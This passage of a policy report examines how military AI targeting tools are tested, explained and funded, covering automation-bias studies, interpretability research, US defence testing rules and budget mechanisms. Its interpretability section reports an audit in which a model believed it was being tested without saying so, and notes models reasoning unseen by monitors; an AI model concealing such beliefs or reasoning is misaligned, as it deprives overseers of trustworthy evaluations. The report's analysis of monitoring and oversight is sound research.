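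In war, the officer may not learn what was in the building until weeks later, if ever, and Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. The obvious remedy is to train officers on past cases where analysts have established the truth. Officers could work through hundreds of these before using the tool in operations, which would mainly take their own time and the analysts'.

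### What is known about military users

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a target identification task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet identified the target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, the cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

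That is mildly reassuring, but the cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The public also did the experiment earlier than the cadets, so growing familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that military training caused it. The published design compares sources of advice and doesn't test explanations, and a 12-minute survey doesn't recreate the pressure of a real headquarters.

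Pressure can also make people rely too little on a system. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool may therefore lower r while its remaining errors become harder to find.

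### What a language model's explanation is worth

The officer's tool may run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. If the officer asks why the tool recommended a building, it might write that lorries have been arriving there at night. The model generates this explanation in much the same way as any other text. So, like the textual explanations in DARPA's programme, the explanation may be convincing without describing what drove the recommendation.

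Checking whether the explanation is accurate requires more than reading it closely. A tester can delete the lorry sightings from the input and run the case again. If the tool still recommends the building, the lorries were not necessary to its choice. The test must be repeated because the output varies, and it shows only whether one stated reason mattered. But it is cheap, and a buyer could require it for a sample of cases.

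Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The earlier evidence that this text is becoming less useful to monitors also applies to officers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An officer who reads all of a model's written reasoning may therefore see less of what determined the answer than with earlier models.

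Interpretability researchers study the model's internal activity instead. Their hopes have risen and fallen several times. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a breakthrough in 2023 let researchers link combinations of artificial neurons to concepts. But by 2024 and 2025, different teams were mapping these links differently in the same model, and using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

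Anthropic's team long aimed for a complete account of how a model works, broken down into parts people can understand. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted its priorities towards work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from full reverse-engineering.

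*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. It starts with an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point. One copy of the model describes the activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers using only that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately, so a description that leaves out a lot of information scores badly.

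However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and a fluent description can still be wrong. The team therefore checked its findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the tool than without it.

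These results apply to testers, who have time to check a surprising description. Anthropic already builds production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The department would also need access from the vendor to read the activations of a closed commercial model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so government testers could start with those models.

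Some researchers think the field moved away from complete explanations too early. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons in large models can be understood, and estimated that about 90% of those examined in one open model have one main function. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important advance but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still need to explain how billions of connections combined to choose a particular building as a target.

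### Explain it, test it or train with it

Those who think explanation is necessary for responsible command argue that a commander has to judge whether the expected military gain from a particular strike justifies the risk to civilians, and that a 94% success rate on past cases doesn't answer that question. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) describes, without fully sharing, the worry that if nobody can follow how a system reaches its output, people are less able to catch errors as they develop, and investigators can't properly assess an operation afterwards.

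The experiments give little reason to think that explanations improve people's judgment. A commander who reads a convincing but inaccurate reason is worse off than one who knows that no reason is available. The commander mostly needs evidence about the building and its surroundings, which staff can supply without explaining the model. Investigators do need records, but a log of the inputs, the software version, the output and the officer's decision would be more useful to them than the model's explanation of its output.

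The opposing view is that measured performance is what counts. Wood argues that an opaque system can earn trust by working as intended under many conditions, just as people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. This view fits the experimental record better, but its weakness is that an enemy has every reason to create conditions the testers did not try. A model that recognizes fuel lorries by the surrounding car park will pass tests where the lorries always appear in one. A saliency map could expose that flaw in an afternoon, but testing on more images of the same kind would not.

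The dispute is partly about who reads the explanation. Testers can use it to look for bad reasons and then design a test to confirm them. The officer mostly needs to know when to be suspicious, and can also learn that from test results if testers break them down by condition.

Suppose that of 100 recommendations, 80 come in clear weather, where the tool is right 95% of the time, and 20 come under cloud, where it is right 70% of the time. Overall, it is still right 90% of the time. The screen marks the cloudy cases, and the officer checks those 20 against another source and accepts the rest. If the officer corrects five of the six errors among the 20 and wrongly rejects one good recommendation, the team gets 94 right. That is better than every row in the table above, and the team achieves it without explanations of individual outputs. The four errors in clear weather still get through, because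 the warning helps only with weaknesses that testers have already found.

Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experimental work, which found that people made better decisions when they saw a model's uncertainty along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone.

As a third approach, Wood proposes treating opaque systems as armies treat working dogs. A handler can't see why a dog does what it does, but has trained with it long enough to sense when it is likely to go wrong. An AI system's handler would likewise help train it, try to trick and break it, decide when conditions are safe enough to use it, help repair it, and be responsible for what it does. Wood adds that explanations could help a handler who already knew the system, but could also create a false sense of security.

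Unlike most experiments, the proposal accounts for learning, and it makes clear who is responsible for a bad strike. Wood admits that the analogy is imperfect. A fault in networked software can spread to every copy, whereas a dog's mistake affects only that dog. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

A harder problem is that a dog stays the same, while the Pentagon wants users to have the latest models, so a handler's instincts about a model might be out of date before they become reliable. Maven also has too many users for all of them to take part in developing it. And a dog handler sees the dog bite the wrong person, while a targeting officer may never learn of a mistake. The approach therefore suits a system that changes rarely and has a few dedicated operators, such as fixed software used by a drone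 unit. Even there, saying that a handler's instinct helps is a claim about r, and testers should measure whether handlers catch more errors than other trained users.

### Which research deserves public money

The strongest case is for displays that warn officers when a tool is likely to be wrong, such as uncertainty estimates, alerts that conditions differ from those in the tests, and direct links to evidence the officer can check. These are meant to help officers catch the tool's errors, and officers can use them without understanding the model. Companies have good commercial reasons to pay for explanations that customers like and accept, but much less reason to pay for research into how many bad strikes an officer would stop.

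Experiments on explanations and feedback come next, because their results could change how forces train every operator. Researchers would randomly assign officers to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. With 43 officers in each of the four groups, as calculated earlier, the experiment would need 172 officers. If each spends ten minutes on each of 100 recommendations, the experiment takes about a year and a half of one person's working time. It could detect a large difference between two groups, but measuring how much feedback changes the value of explanations would need a bigger trial. A funder should require every such study to report a and r separately, along with the accuracy of the tool on its own.

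Interpretability for testers also deserves public funding, but with a narrower scope. AI companies already pay for the basic science because they need it to monitor their own models. Governments would add more by paying independent testers to check whether readings of a model's internals predict its errors on military tasks, starting with open models. For closed models, the department would have to negotiate access in the contract, and a smaller buyer might not get it.

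Better-written explanations for the officer have the weakest claim to funding, at least until a trial shows that they raise r. When the army laboratory made explanations more persuasive, people followed the model more often but did not become more accurate.

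## What do defence rules on testing require, and is the work funded?

American defence rules require testing of AI-enabled weapons and most military software but provide no money for it, so the programme that buys a system usually has to pay for the tests. The most detailed advice on testing AI is split between a binding manual for operational testers and guidance that programmes can ignore. Since late 2025 Congress and the President have ordered more work on AI testing, while the Pentagon has been reducing oversight of tests in general.

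### Which rules bind, and who pays

A Pentagon directive sets policy, an instruction assigns duties under that policy, and a manual gives procedures. Staff must follow all three unless they have a waiver. Frameworks, guidebooks and toolkits are only advice. For this reason, GAO's December 2025 review of weapons testing examined policies but left out test guidance, which is generally optional.

Good guidance can have little effect when it is optional. The Air Force's AI guidebook, developed with MIT, guides programme managers from defining the problem to specifying what the vendor must deliver. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, calls it the most structured process available in any service, but says programme offices adopt it inconsistently because it is informal.

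| Rule | Date and status | Binding? | What it requires or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, autonomy in weapons | 2012, revised 2023; the President ordered an update in June 2026 | Yes | Realistic tests; senior review of some autonomous weapons |
| Instruction 5000.89, test and evaluation | 2020; now mainly for developmental testing; revision in draft | Yes | A test strategy, with repeated testing in the software pathway |
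| Instruction 5000.98, operational testing | 2024; replaced the operational part of 5000.89 | Yes | Operational testing, with testers helping to plan the purchase |
| Manual 5000.101, operational testing of AI | 2024 | Yes | Test data independent of the vendor's training data |
| Instruction 5000.87, software pathway | 2020; changes to software policy ordered in September 2026 | Yes | A test strategy and an agreement with users |
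| Digital and AI office's test strategy framework and guidance | 2024; apparently not withdrawn | No | Advice on how to test AI |

None of these rules provides money. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers rely on programmes for funding and have none of their own to invest in tools, which is difficult for programmes with small budgets. The Test Resource Management Center pays for test projects too large for one service, but the projects have to meet the needs of several services, so a set of labelled images for one headquarters tool probably wouldn't qualify.

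The most useful binding rule for the officer's targeting tool, in manual 5000.101, is that the government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data. If the contractor had trained the tool on the same 1,000 past cases that the testers use, the 94% score might only reflect memorization of those cases. The manual also introduces Data Cards and Model Cards, which are standard documents describing datasets and models. The operational test office wrote the manual in 2024 but has since lost its emerging technologies directorate, so it is unclear who will keep it up to date.

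Courtney reports that each service's test authority also decides for itself how much evidence is enough, setting its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and simulated attacks. Suppose the Air Force has certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy would not have to read the Air Force's evidence and would run a separate evaluation. Some new testing is sensible because ship turbines work under different conditions, but without a common standard the Navy would also pay to repeat tests whose results would still apply.

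### What the rule on autonomous weapons covers

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires thorough checks of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational tests to show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. The directive does not specify how many trials to run or what error rate is acceptable.

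Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 revision clarified which ones, according to an account published by DOD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme. Lawfare judged the revised directive not very different in substance from the original.

The officer's tool probably falls outside these rules because it recommends targets to a person and is not itself a weapon. Even if the department treated it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, it would not normally need the senior review. This leaves a gap in the rules, because errors in a tool that recommends targets for thousands of strikes can do more harm than a single autonomous drone.

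The gap may matter more in future. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine acknowledges that this requires clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A department official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

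### Where general test policy falls short

GAO compared the department's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins and threads, and collecting feedback from users throughout. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a product that developers update to match the real one. A digital thread is the linked record of the product's data from design to use. With both, testers can try a change before anybody builds it.

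The policies included parts of these practices, mostly for software and urgent purchases. They largely omitted the practices for major programmes and the middle tier of acquisition, which account for most weapons spending. For example, instruction 5000.89 requires every programme to repeat cyber tests, but it requires a plan for repeating other tests only in the software pathway. The same model may therefore be subject to better testing rules in a headquarters tool than in a missile.

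GAO made 13 recommendations. In twelve of them, it asked the Air Force, the Army, the Navy and the department's test offices to do the same three things: let testers help plan each purchase, plan repeated tests that use digital twins, and sign agreements with users about their feedback. In the thirteenth, it asked the acquisition chief to require programmes to take testers' advice when planning a purchase.

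The department agreed with seven recommendations and partly agreed with five. It rejected the one on the Navy's agreement with users because the Navy considered its existing consultation with fleet operators sufficient.

Agreement with GAO's recommendations may not change much. The Air Force accepted all three it received but said that existing policy already met two of them, although GAO had examined that policy and found it inadequate. The department's test offices said they could not require testers' involvement until the acquisition chief changed acquisition policy. The Navy preferred to wait for the department. The Army agreed to all of its recommendations, but its test policy dates from 2018 and officials could not say when they would publish a new one.

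The department also asked GAO to estimate what the changes would cost and save, but GAO did not. The request was reasonable because a digital twin can be expensive, and the testers who would use it have no money to buy one.

In November 2025 the department also complained that the draft report unfairly blamed testing for delays. This was surprising because only six months earlier Hegseth had blamed the operational test office for slowing deployment. GAO changed its wording to make clear that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late.

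### One tool's path through the software rules

The software pathway suits AI better than the routes for ships and missiles because it is designed for frequent releases and continuous contact with users. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested the pathway's rules on an invented programme much like the officer's tool. The system combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and has to work at the front with poor communications. For comparison, they applied the same steps to conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

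They divided the planning phase into five episodes, from obtaining data to human oversight, and judged whether the rules gave a programme office explicit, partial or no support in each. In the data episode, an office can follow every rule and still leave testers without what they need.

The office must write its plans before development begins. Instruction 5000.83 requires it to protect sensitive data. Instruction 5010.44 helps it negotiate the rights to use that data for training, testing and retraining. Instruction 5000.82 and the department's data strategy set general expectations for who looks after the data. But none of them requires the programme to record where each image came from, sets a standard for label accuracy, or specifies what data the vendor must hand over for retraining. Lugo and Davis therefore rate the support as partial.

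Suppose the office signs a contract that leaves those things out. A year later, testers need cases that weren't used to train the model, as manual 5000.101 requires. Without a record of the training data, they can't show that their cases are new. They can negotiate with the vendor for the records, which it may charge for, or they can collect and label new cases at the programme's expense. Air Force testers told GAO that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. A vendor that updates its model every month would release about twelve versions in that time.

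The same problem affects the test plan. Instruction 5000.87 requires the programme office to write a test strategy, and 5000.89 sets general expectations for it. For the details of testing AI, Lugo and Davis list a framework and guidance from the digital and AI office, both from 2024, which they class as supplemental. They conclude that the rules as a whole are a workable basis for testing AI, but that programme offices have to interpret them themselves and do so inconsistently. They also list the digital and AI office's Responsible AI toolkit, but the budget line that paid for it has had no funding request since 2025.

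The study probably understates what is mandatory, because its table of principal documents includes 5000.89 but omits 5000.98 and manual 5000.101, which bind operational testers. Two researchers who set out to collect the rules left out the main manual on operational testing of AI, so a busy programme office could easily do the same. The study is also a paper exercise whose ratings depend on the researchers' judgement, and it cannot show what real programmes do.

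Lugo and Davis propose adding an AI branch to the software pathway and revising the planning documents that programmes must already write. That would be cheaper than creating a new pathway. Requiring a line in the data plan, such as one on the origin of the training data, takes little effort before the contract is signed and may save a year afterwards.

A department-wide software instruction from September 2026 partly moves in this direction. It directs programmes to plan tests early and to connect operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and release their software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. It also requires contracts to secure enough data rights to maintain and modify the software. Automation should make repeated tests much cheaper, but it can't replace the officers in a trial of the human-machine team.

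### New rules that favour speed

In a November 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the department to turn its acquisition system into a "warfighting acquisition system". He told officials to modernize test infrastructure, reduce test oversight, adapt the approach to testing and streamline requirements. GAO did not assess the memorandum's effects because it had sent its draft report to the department months earlier, but it noted that the memorandum was in line with several of GAO's leading practices.

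A secretary can cut oversight with a memorandum, but new test facilities need appropriations and often take years to build. Better infrastructure might make up for less oversight if it were in place before the cuts.

Congress made its own changes to testing in the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of the act, *Fostering Innovation & Technology*, lists an alternative test and evaluation pathway for new warfighting capabilities, a digital test environment and a pilot programme to use commercial software innovations in testing. A separate pathway makes sense for AI, which doesn't fit the traditional order of tests, but it could become a way to avoid independent testers. Whether it does will depend on which tests the pathway would replace and who would approve the plans, neither of which the summary specifies.

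Courtney reports that the same act also requires a team to assess AI models across the department, with a framework that includes performance standards and testing procedures, and gave the Secretary until June 2026 to set the team up. Another section requires a policy on threats such as tampering with models or planting instructions in their inputs. The act doesn't fund this work.

Speed targets can also conflict with existing checks. A model needs a security approval, called an authority to operate, before it can run on a military network. This routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services, far longer than the AI strategy's 30-day target for new models. The strategy's Barrier Removal Board can grant waivers, but Courtney objects that it deals with obstacles one at a time. A standing certificate that all the services accept would save time on every model without waiving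 any checks.

A memorandum on drone defences that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 goes further. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that offices must use test results from other services to speed up approvals, and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Avoiding this duplication could save a lot of money. The memorandum also tells officials to grant interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk.

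Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of drone defence. The reported rules don't require an explanation for an approval, so an official with doubtful test results has a personal reason to approve. This may be the right incentive for a jammer that might save a unit from a drone attack tonight, but it would be dangerous for the officer's targeting tool, whose failures are harder to notice.

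### What followed the Senate exchange

At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said defence policy was probably lagging behind the growth in autonomous weapons, Military Times reported. She was particularly concerned that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He also expected policy to change more often than in the past.

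On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. He also gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. There seems to be no public sign that the department met either deadline, although the test methods may be classified.

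The memorandum also withdrew the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had required agencies to test high-impact AI under realistic conditions. The new policy requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It does not list explainability, and the closest requirement is controllability, which means being able to monitor and correct a system. The President also asked for research on all four properties and a plan for an AI test range, but only if money is available.

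On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act that would put the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that systems would have to let operators intervene, give them adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The last requirement would create demand for explainability research, because somebody would have to work out what counts as a record of an AI model's logic. The bill would also set up a repository of incidents. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

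Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He was not very worried about a new directive, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the department would move too fast to think through the consequences. Horowitz's argument is weaker for tools like the officer's, because their errors may go unnoticed.

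The Senate draft may also weaken the independence of testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests. Testers inside the command would know the equipment well and could start quickly, but they would work for the commander who wants to use it.

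Congress had not settled the final act by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and any of these provisions could change or disappear.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow, and it applies to AI across the ministry, including decision-support tools and weapons. Teams must consider safety, legal and ethical risks from the start and keep collecting evidence throughout a system's life.

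The directive implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, understanding, requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role, and requires designers to build in ways to make this possible. A British version of the officer's tool would therefore be subject to a binding rule on explainability, which the American version seems to lack. But the British directive provides no dedicated funding either. The ministry also publishes little about the testing of individual systems, so outsiders can't tell whether the stronger rule leads to more evidence.

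In 2021, NATO members adopted six principles for responsible use of AI, including one on reliability and one on explainability and traceability. These are commitments by governments and contain no test procedures. In early 2023, NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard that it hoped to finish that year. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO was still calling for a shared system of testing and evaluation.

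A common standard would help smaller allies most. A country that buys the American targeting tool must either trust American test results, which it may not be allowed to see in full, or pay for its own trial with its own officers. If the allies agreed on what evidence to exchange, each could spend its money on testing the conditions that differ, such as local terrain, sensors and rules of engagement.

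### Tests, waivers or paperwork

The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is the longest-running case. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon later would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

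The review could have influenced weapons without ever taking place, if developers avoided designs that would trigger it. But that would be hard to prove, and nobody outside the department can point to a test that the review produced. According to Breaking Defense, the working group that the department added in 2023 supports the review by assembling what Horowitz called the "paper package" for senior officials. The package can only contain results from tests that a programme has already paid for.

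The services also differ in their rules on involving testers early. Army policy requires testers to be involved in planning every purchase, and Air Force policy requires this for developmental testers. Navy policy adds nothing to the department's weaker rules. Yet test officials in all three services told GAO that they are not always involved early. Officials in nearly half of the eight programmes GAO examined across the services said they had not asked testers for advice on the plan. Eight programmes are too few to show that the stronger rules made no difference, but those rules did not guarantee compliance.

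The Senate's draft act could create a third case by making the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work against adaptive enemies. In the same year, the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's appropriation by two-thirds. If both are approved, the office will have to choose between examining a few systems properly and reading other people's reports on many.

Operational testing of major weapons has a better record, although programmes pay for much of that too. By law a major programme can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, so the manager of a missile programme finds the money for the test. Software has no production line to hold up, so the manager of the targeting tool can spend the test money on new features and still field the tool.

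## How can evaluation be given money of its own?

A legislature can give evaluation its own budget line, a share of other budgets or a central fund, and it can withhold development money until test results arrive. In the United States, these methods have protected funding better than testing itself. Congress has twice voted extra money for independent oversight since 2024, but oversight still shrank.

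If evaluation has no money of its own and the vendor of a targeting tool raises its bill by $2 million, the test is the easiest thing for the programme manager to cut, because nobody outside the programme will miss it for a while.

### A separate budget line

Testing with its own program element is harder to cut quietly, and its money is harder to move elsewhere. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, the statement that explains that year's law, requires the department to get approval before moving more than $15 million or 20% of a research line, whichever is less, into or out of that line. Separate transfers count towards one total.

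These limits don't protect an activity inside a bigger line. Under them, the department could have taken at most $1.8 million from the $8.9 million Responsible AI line without asking. If that work now sits inside the $645.9 million Alpha-1 line, the department can spend all $8.9 million on something else in Alpha-1 without asking, because no money would leave the line.

Congress can further protect money by designating it "only for" a stated purpose, which requires the department to keep it at the stated amount. The fiscal 2026 agreement did this with $500 million for makers of solid rocket motors, of which $150 million was only for qualifying and testing new suppliers. This is a recent precedent for reserving 30% of an investment for tests, though it is too new to have produced many results.

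In an older precedent, Congress has funded military medical research of its own choosing since 1992. The 2027 bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) reserves at least $916.5 million for this research, or 44% of the bill's money for medical research and development. The minimum has lasted because Congress renews it each year.

The simplest way around a separate budget line is to stop requesting money for it, as the department did with Responsible AI. A programme can also relabel its spending. Firing a rocket motor on a test stand is clearly a test, but a software contractor could describe ordinary debugging as evaluation. A budget line for testing the officer's tool would have to exclude work by the tool's developer, or much of the money might pay for engineering that would have happened anyway.

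### A fixed share of other budgets

A fixed-share rule makes test money grow automatically with the spending that creates the need for tests. The main precedent is the small-business research set-aside, which since 1982 has required federal agencies with large research budgets to reserve part of their outside research spending for small companies. The required share reached 3.2% in fiscal 2017.

The set-aside has moved a lot of money to small companies over four decades, but GAO reported in 2013 that eight of the eleven participating agencies had not consistently met their spending requirement between 2006 and 2011, partly because they had difficulty deciding what counted as outside research. Congress also let the programme's legal authority lapse at the end of September 2025, which shows that even an old and popular set-aside depends on renewal.

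Funding for operational testing depends more on the choice of base than on the percentage applied to it. The table shows how much several plausible rules would have provided for fiscal 2027.

| Rule | Calculation | Test money in 2027, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the 2025 share of all research | 0.243% of $343.7 billion | 836 |
| Hold the 2026 share of all research | 0.160% of $343.7 billion | 549 |
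| Hold the 2026 share of discretionary research, as requested | 0.230% of about $220 billion | 508 |
| The same share, applied to the Senate committee's draft | 0.230% of $203 billion | 468 |
| 1% of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's full request | 1% of $54.6 billion | 546 |
| 1% of the group's discretionary request | 1% of $1.0 billion | 10 |
| What the department requested for operational testing | | 112 |

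Any of the rules based on research spending would have given the operational test office at least four times what the department requested. But the lowest and highest amounts differ by $368 million, more than the office's whole 2026 appropriation. Whoever writes the rule can choose the base year, whether to count mandatory money, and whether to use the budget request or the final law.

The autonomous warfare group is a more extreme case. One per cent of its budget would have been $2.3 million in 2026, and the 2027 figure depends almost entirely on mandatory funding that may never arrive, so no test organisation could hire people on that basis.

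A levy on the group can also miss money even if no one tries to avoid it. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* describes an additional $3 billion in discretionary funding for the group's drone work, spread across the military services. A levy on only the group's own account would collect nothing from that $3 billion, while extending it to the services' share would raise another $30 million.

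A share of total research spending is a crude measure of what AI testing needs, because most of that spending has little to do with AI. The request includes about $5 billion for the F-47 fighter. At the 2026 share, that aircraft would add $8 million to operational testing even if there were no new AI tools to test. A commercial AI model that the department buys as a service might add nothing if the money comes from an operating account.

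The cost of a trial does not depend much on the price of the tool, so funding evaluation with a share of each programme's own cost is less precise than it looks. Suppose a proper trial costs $500,000 and a tool has four updates a year that each need one, for a total of $2 million. One per cent of a $5 million programme is $50,000, which would barely pay for the planning, while one per cent of a $500 million programme is $5 million, more than twice what the trials cost.

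Charging for each new version would fit AI better. A programme would set aside a fixed amount each time it fielded a version whose behaviour had changed, with a larger amount for tools that recommend targets than for tools that draft memos. A programme could avoid the charge by calling every update minor, so the testers would have to decide which updates trigger it.

### A fence on development money

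Fencing part of a program's budget gives its manager a reason to get the test finished. Suppose the officer's tool has a development budget of $40 million, and Congress withholds a quarter of it until the operational test office has reported on a trial with officers. The manager then has to complete a $500,000 test to get the remaining $10 million.

Congress has used its control of money this way with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset Microsoft built for the Army that displays information in front of a soldier's eyes. Lawmakers withheld part of the 2022 procurement money until the Army reported on the headset's performance. In a later operational test, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then refused a request for about $400 million to buy more headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better version. This is close to how the system should work,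 and it depended on independent testers whose findings reached Congress.

A fence around funding is weaker when Congress badly wants what the money would buy. In the fiscal 2026 agreement, Congress allowed multi-year contracts for eight types of munition on condition that the department's 2027 request followed the legal rules for such contracts. The department then requested $43.4 billion for munitions contracts as one-off mandatory funding and sent its requests for contracting authority months late. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the department seemed to have ignored both its advice and the long-standing rules. The committee's draft still provides $40.6 billion for multi-year contracts because the country is short of missiles.

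A department can also satisfy a badly written fence with paperwork alone. If the condition is "a report on testing", a thin report will release the money. The condition should specify which result Congress wants reported, such as how many of the tool's wrong recommendations officers rejected in a trial. It should not require a particular score, or testers will be pressured to produce it.

A fence may also fail to stop the manager in the example from fielding the tool, because the remaining $30 million might be enough. And if the test office has too few staff to run the trial, the programme loses money through no fault of its own, so it has a fair case for a waiver.

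### A research programme over several years

It will take years to develop trials of officers whose tools keep changing, and rules for carrying evidence from one version of a tool to the next. American research money usually stays available for only two years, so a four-year programme depends on several separate decisions by Congress.

DARPA's four-year explainable AI programme shows that giving evaluation its own money can work. But such funding can be unstable. The budget line for test science fell by 69% between 2023 and 2025, then rose more than fivefold in 2026. A laboratory that hired psychologists in 2023 might have lost them by the time the money came back.

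Congress could instead provide several years of funding at once. The House bill also has precedents for this, as it keeps its Golden Dome missile defence fund available for three years and its money for Defense Production Act purchases available until the department has spent it. At the explainable AI programme's average of about $18 million a year, four years would cost about $72 million up front. Later stopgaps and shutdowns would disrupt the work much less, because the researchers would already have their money.

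The department could still hold back such a programme by committing the money slowly, and Congress could take back whatever was left. The White House can also use a "pocket rescission", proposing to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress can respond. Akin expects the Democrats who are about to lead both appropriations committees to insist on limits to this practice. Money with no expiry date is safer from it, but a large unspent balance is tempting to anyone looking for savings.

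### A central fund for programmes to draw on

A central fund could pay for tests that nobody foresaw when writing the budget. When a vendor changes the model behind the officer's tool, the programme office would apply to the fund, and testers could start within weeks.

Military environmental clean-up already works roughly like this. Congress puts money into restoration accounts, and when the department decides a site needs work, it moves money from the account to the budget that will pay for the work. The department can return any money it doesn't need. Funding has been fairly steady. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the 2027 bill provides about $1.2 billion for these accounts, $41.1 million less than in 2026.

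A $100 million test fund on this model would pay for 200 trials a year at $500,000 each. Most of the department's AI tools would never need such a trial. The existing central test investment programme does not fill this role because its projects have to benefit several military services.

The main risk to a central fund is that programmes will use its money to replace their own test spending. Suppose a programme spends $3 million a year of its own money on testing. It gets $2 million from the fund, cuts its own test spending to $1 million and puts the difference into new features. The fund's accounts show $2 million of tests, but there is no more testing than before. A matching rule would help. For instance, the fund could require programmes to keep up their previous test spending and pay only for trials beyond that.

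A test fund that relied on contributions from programmes could lose that income through one sentence in an appropriations act. For example, the law allows the department's account for developing its acquisition workforce to receive money from other sources, but the House bill gives the account $37.5 million for 2027 and forbids any other deposits that year.

### Prizes and small-business awards

Prizes cost little when nobody succeeds. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a long desert course, and no vehicle got further than eight miles. The next year five vehicles finished, and a team from Stanford University won $2 million.

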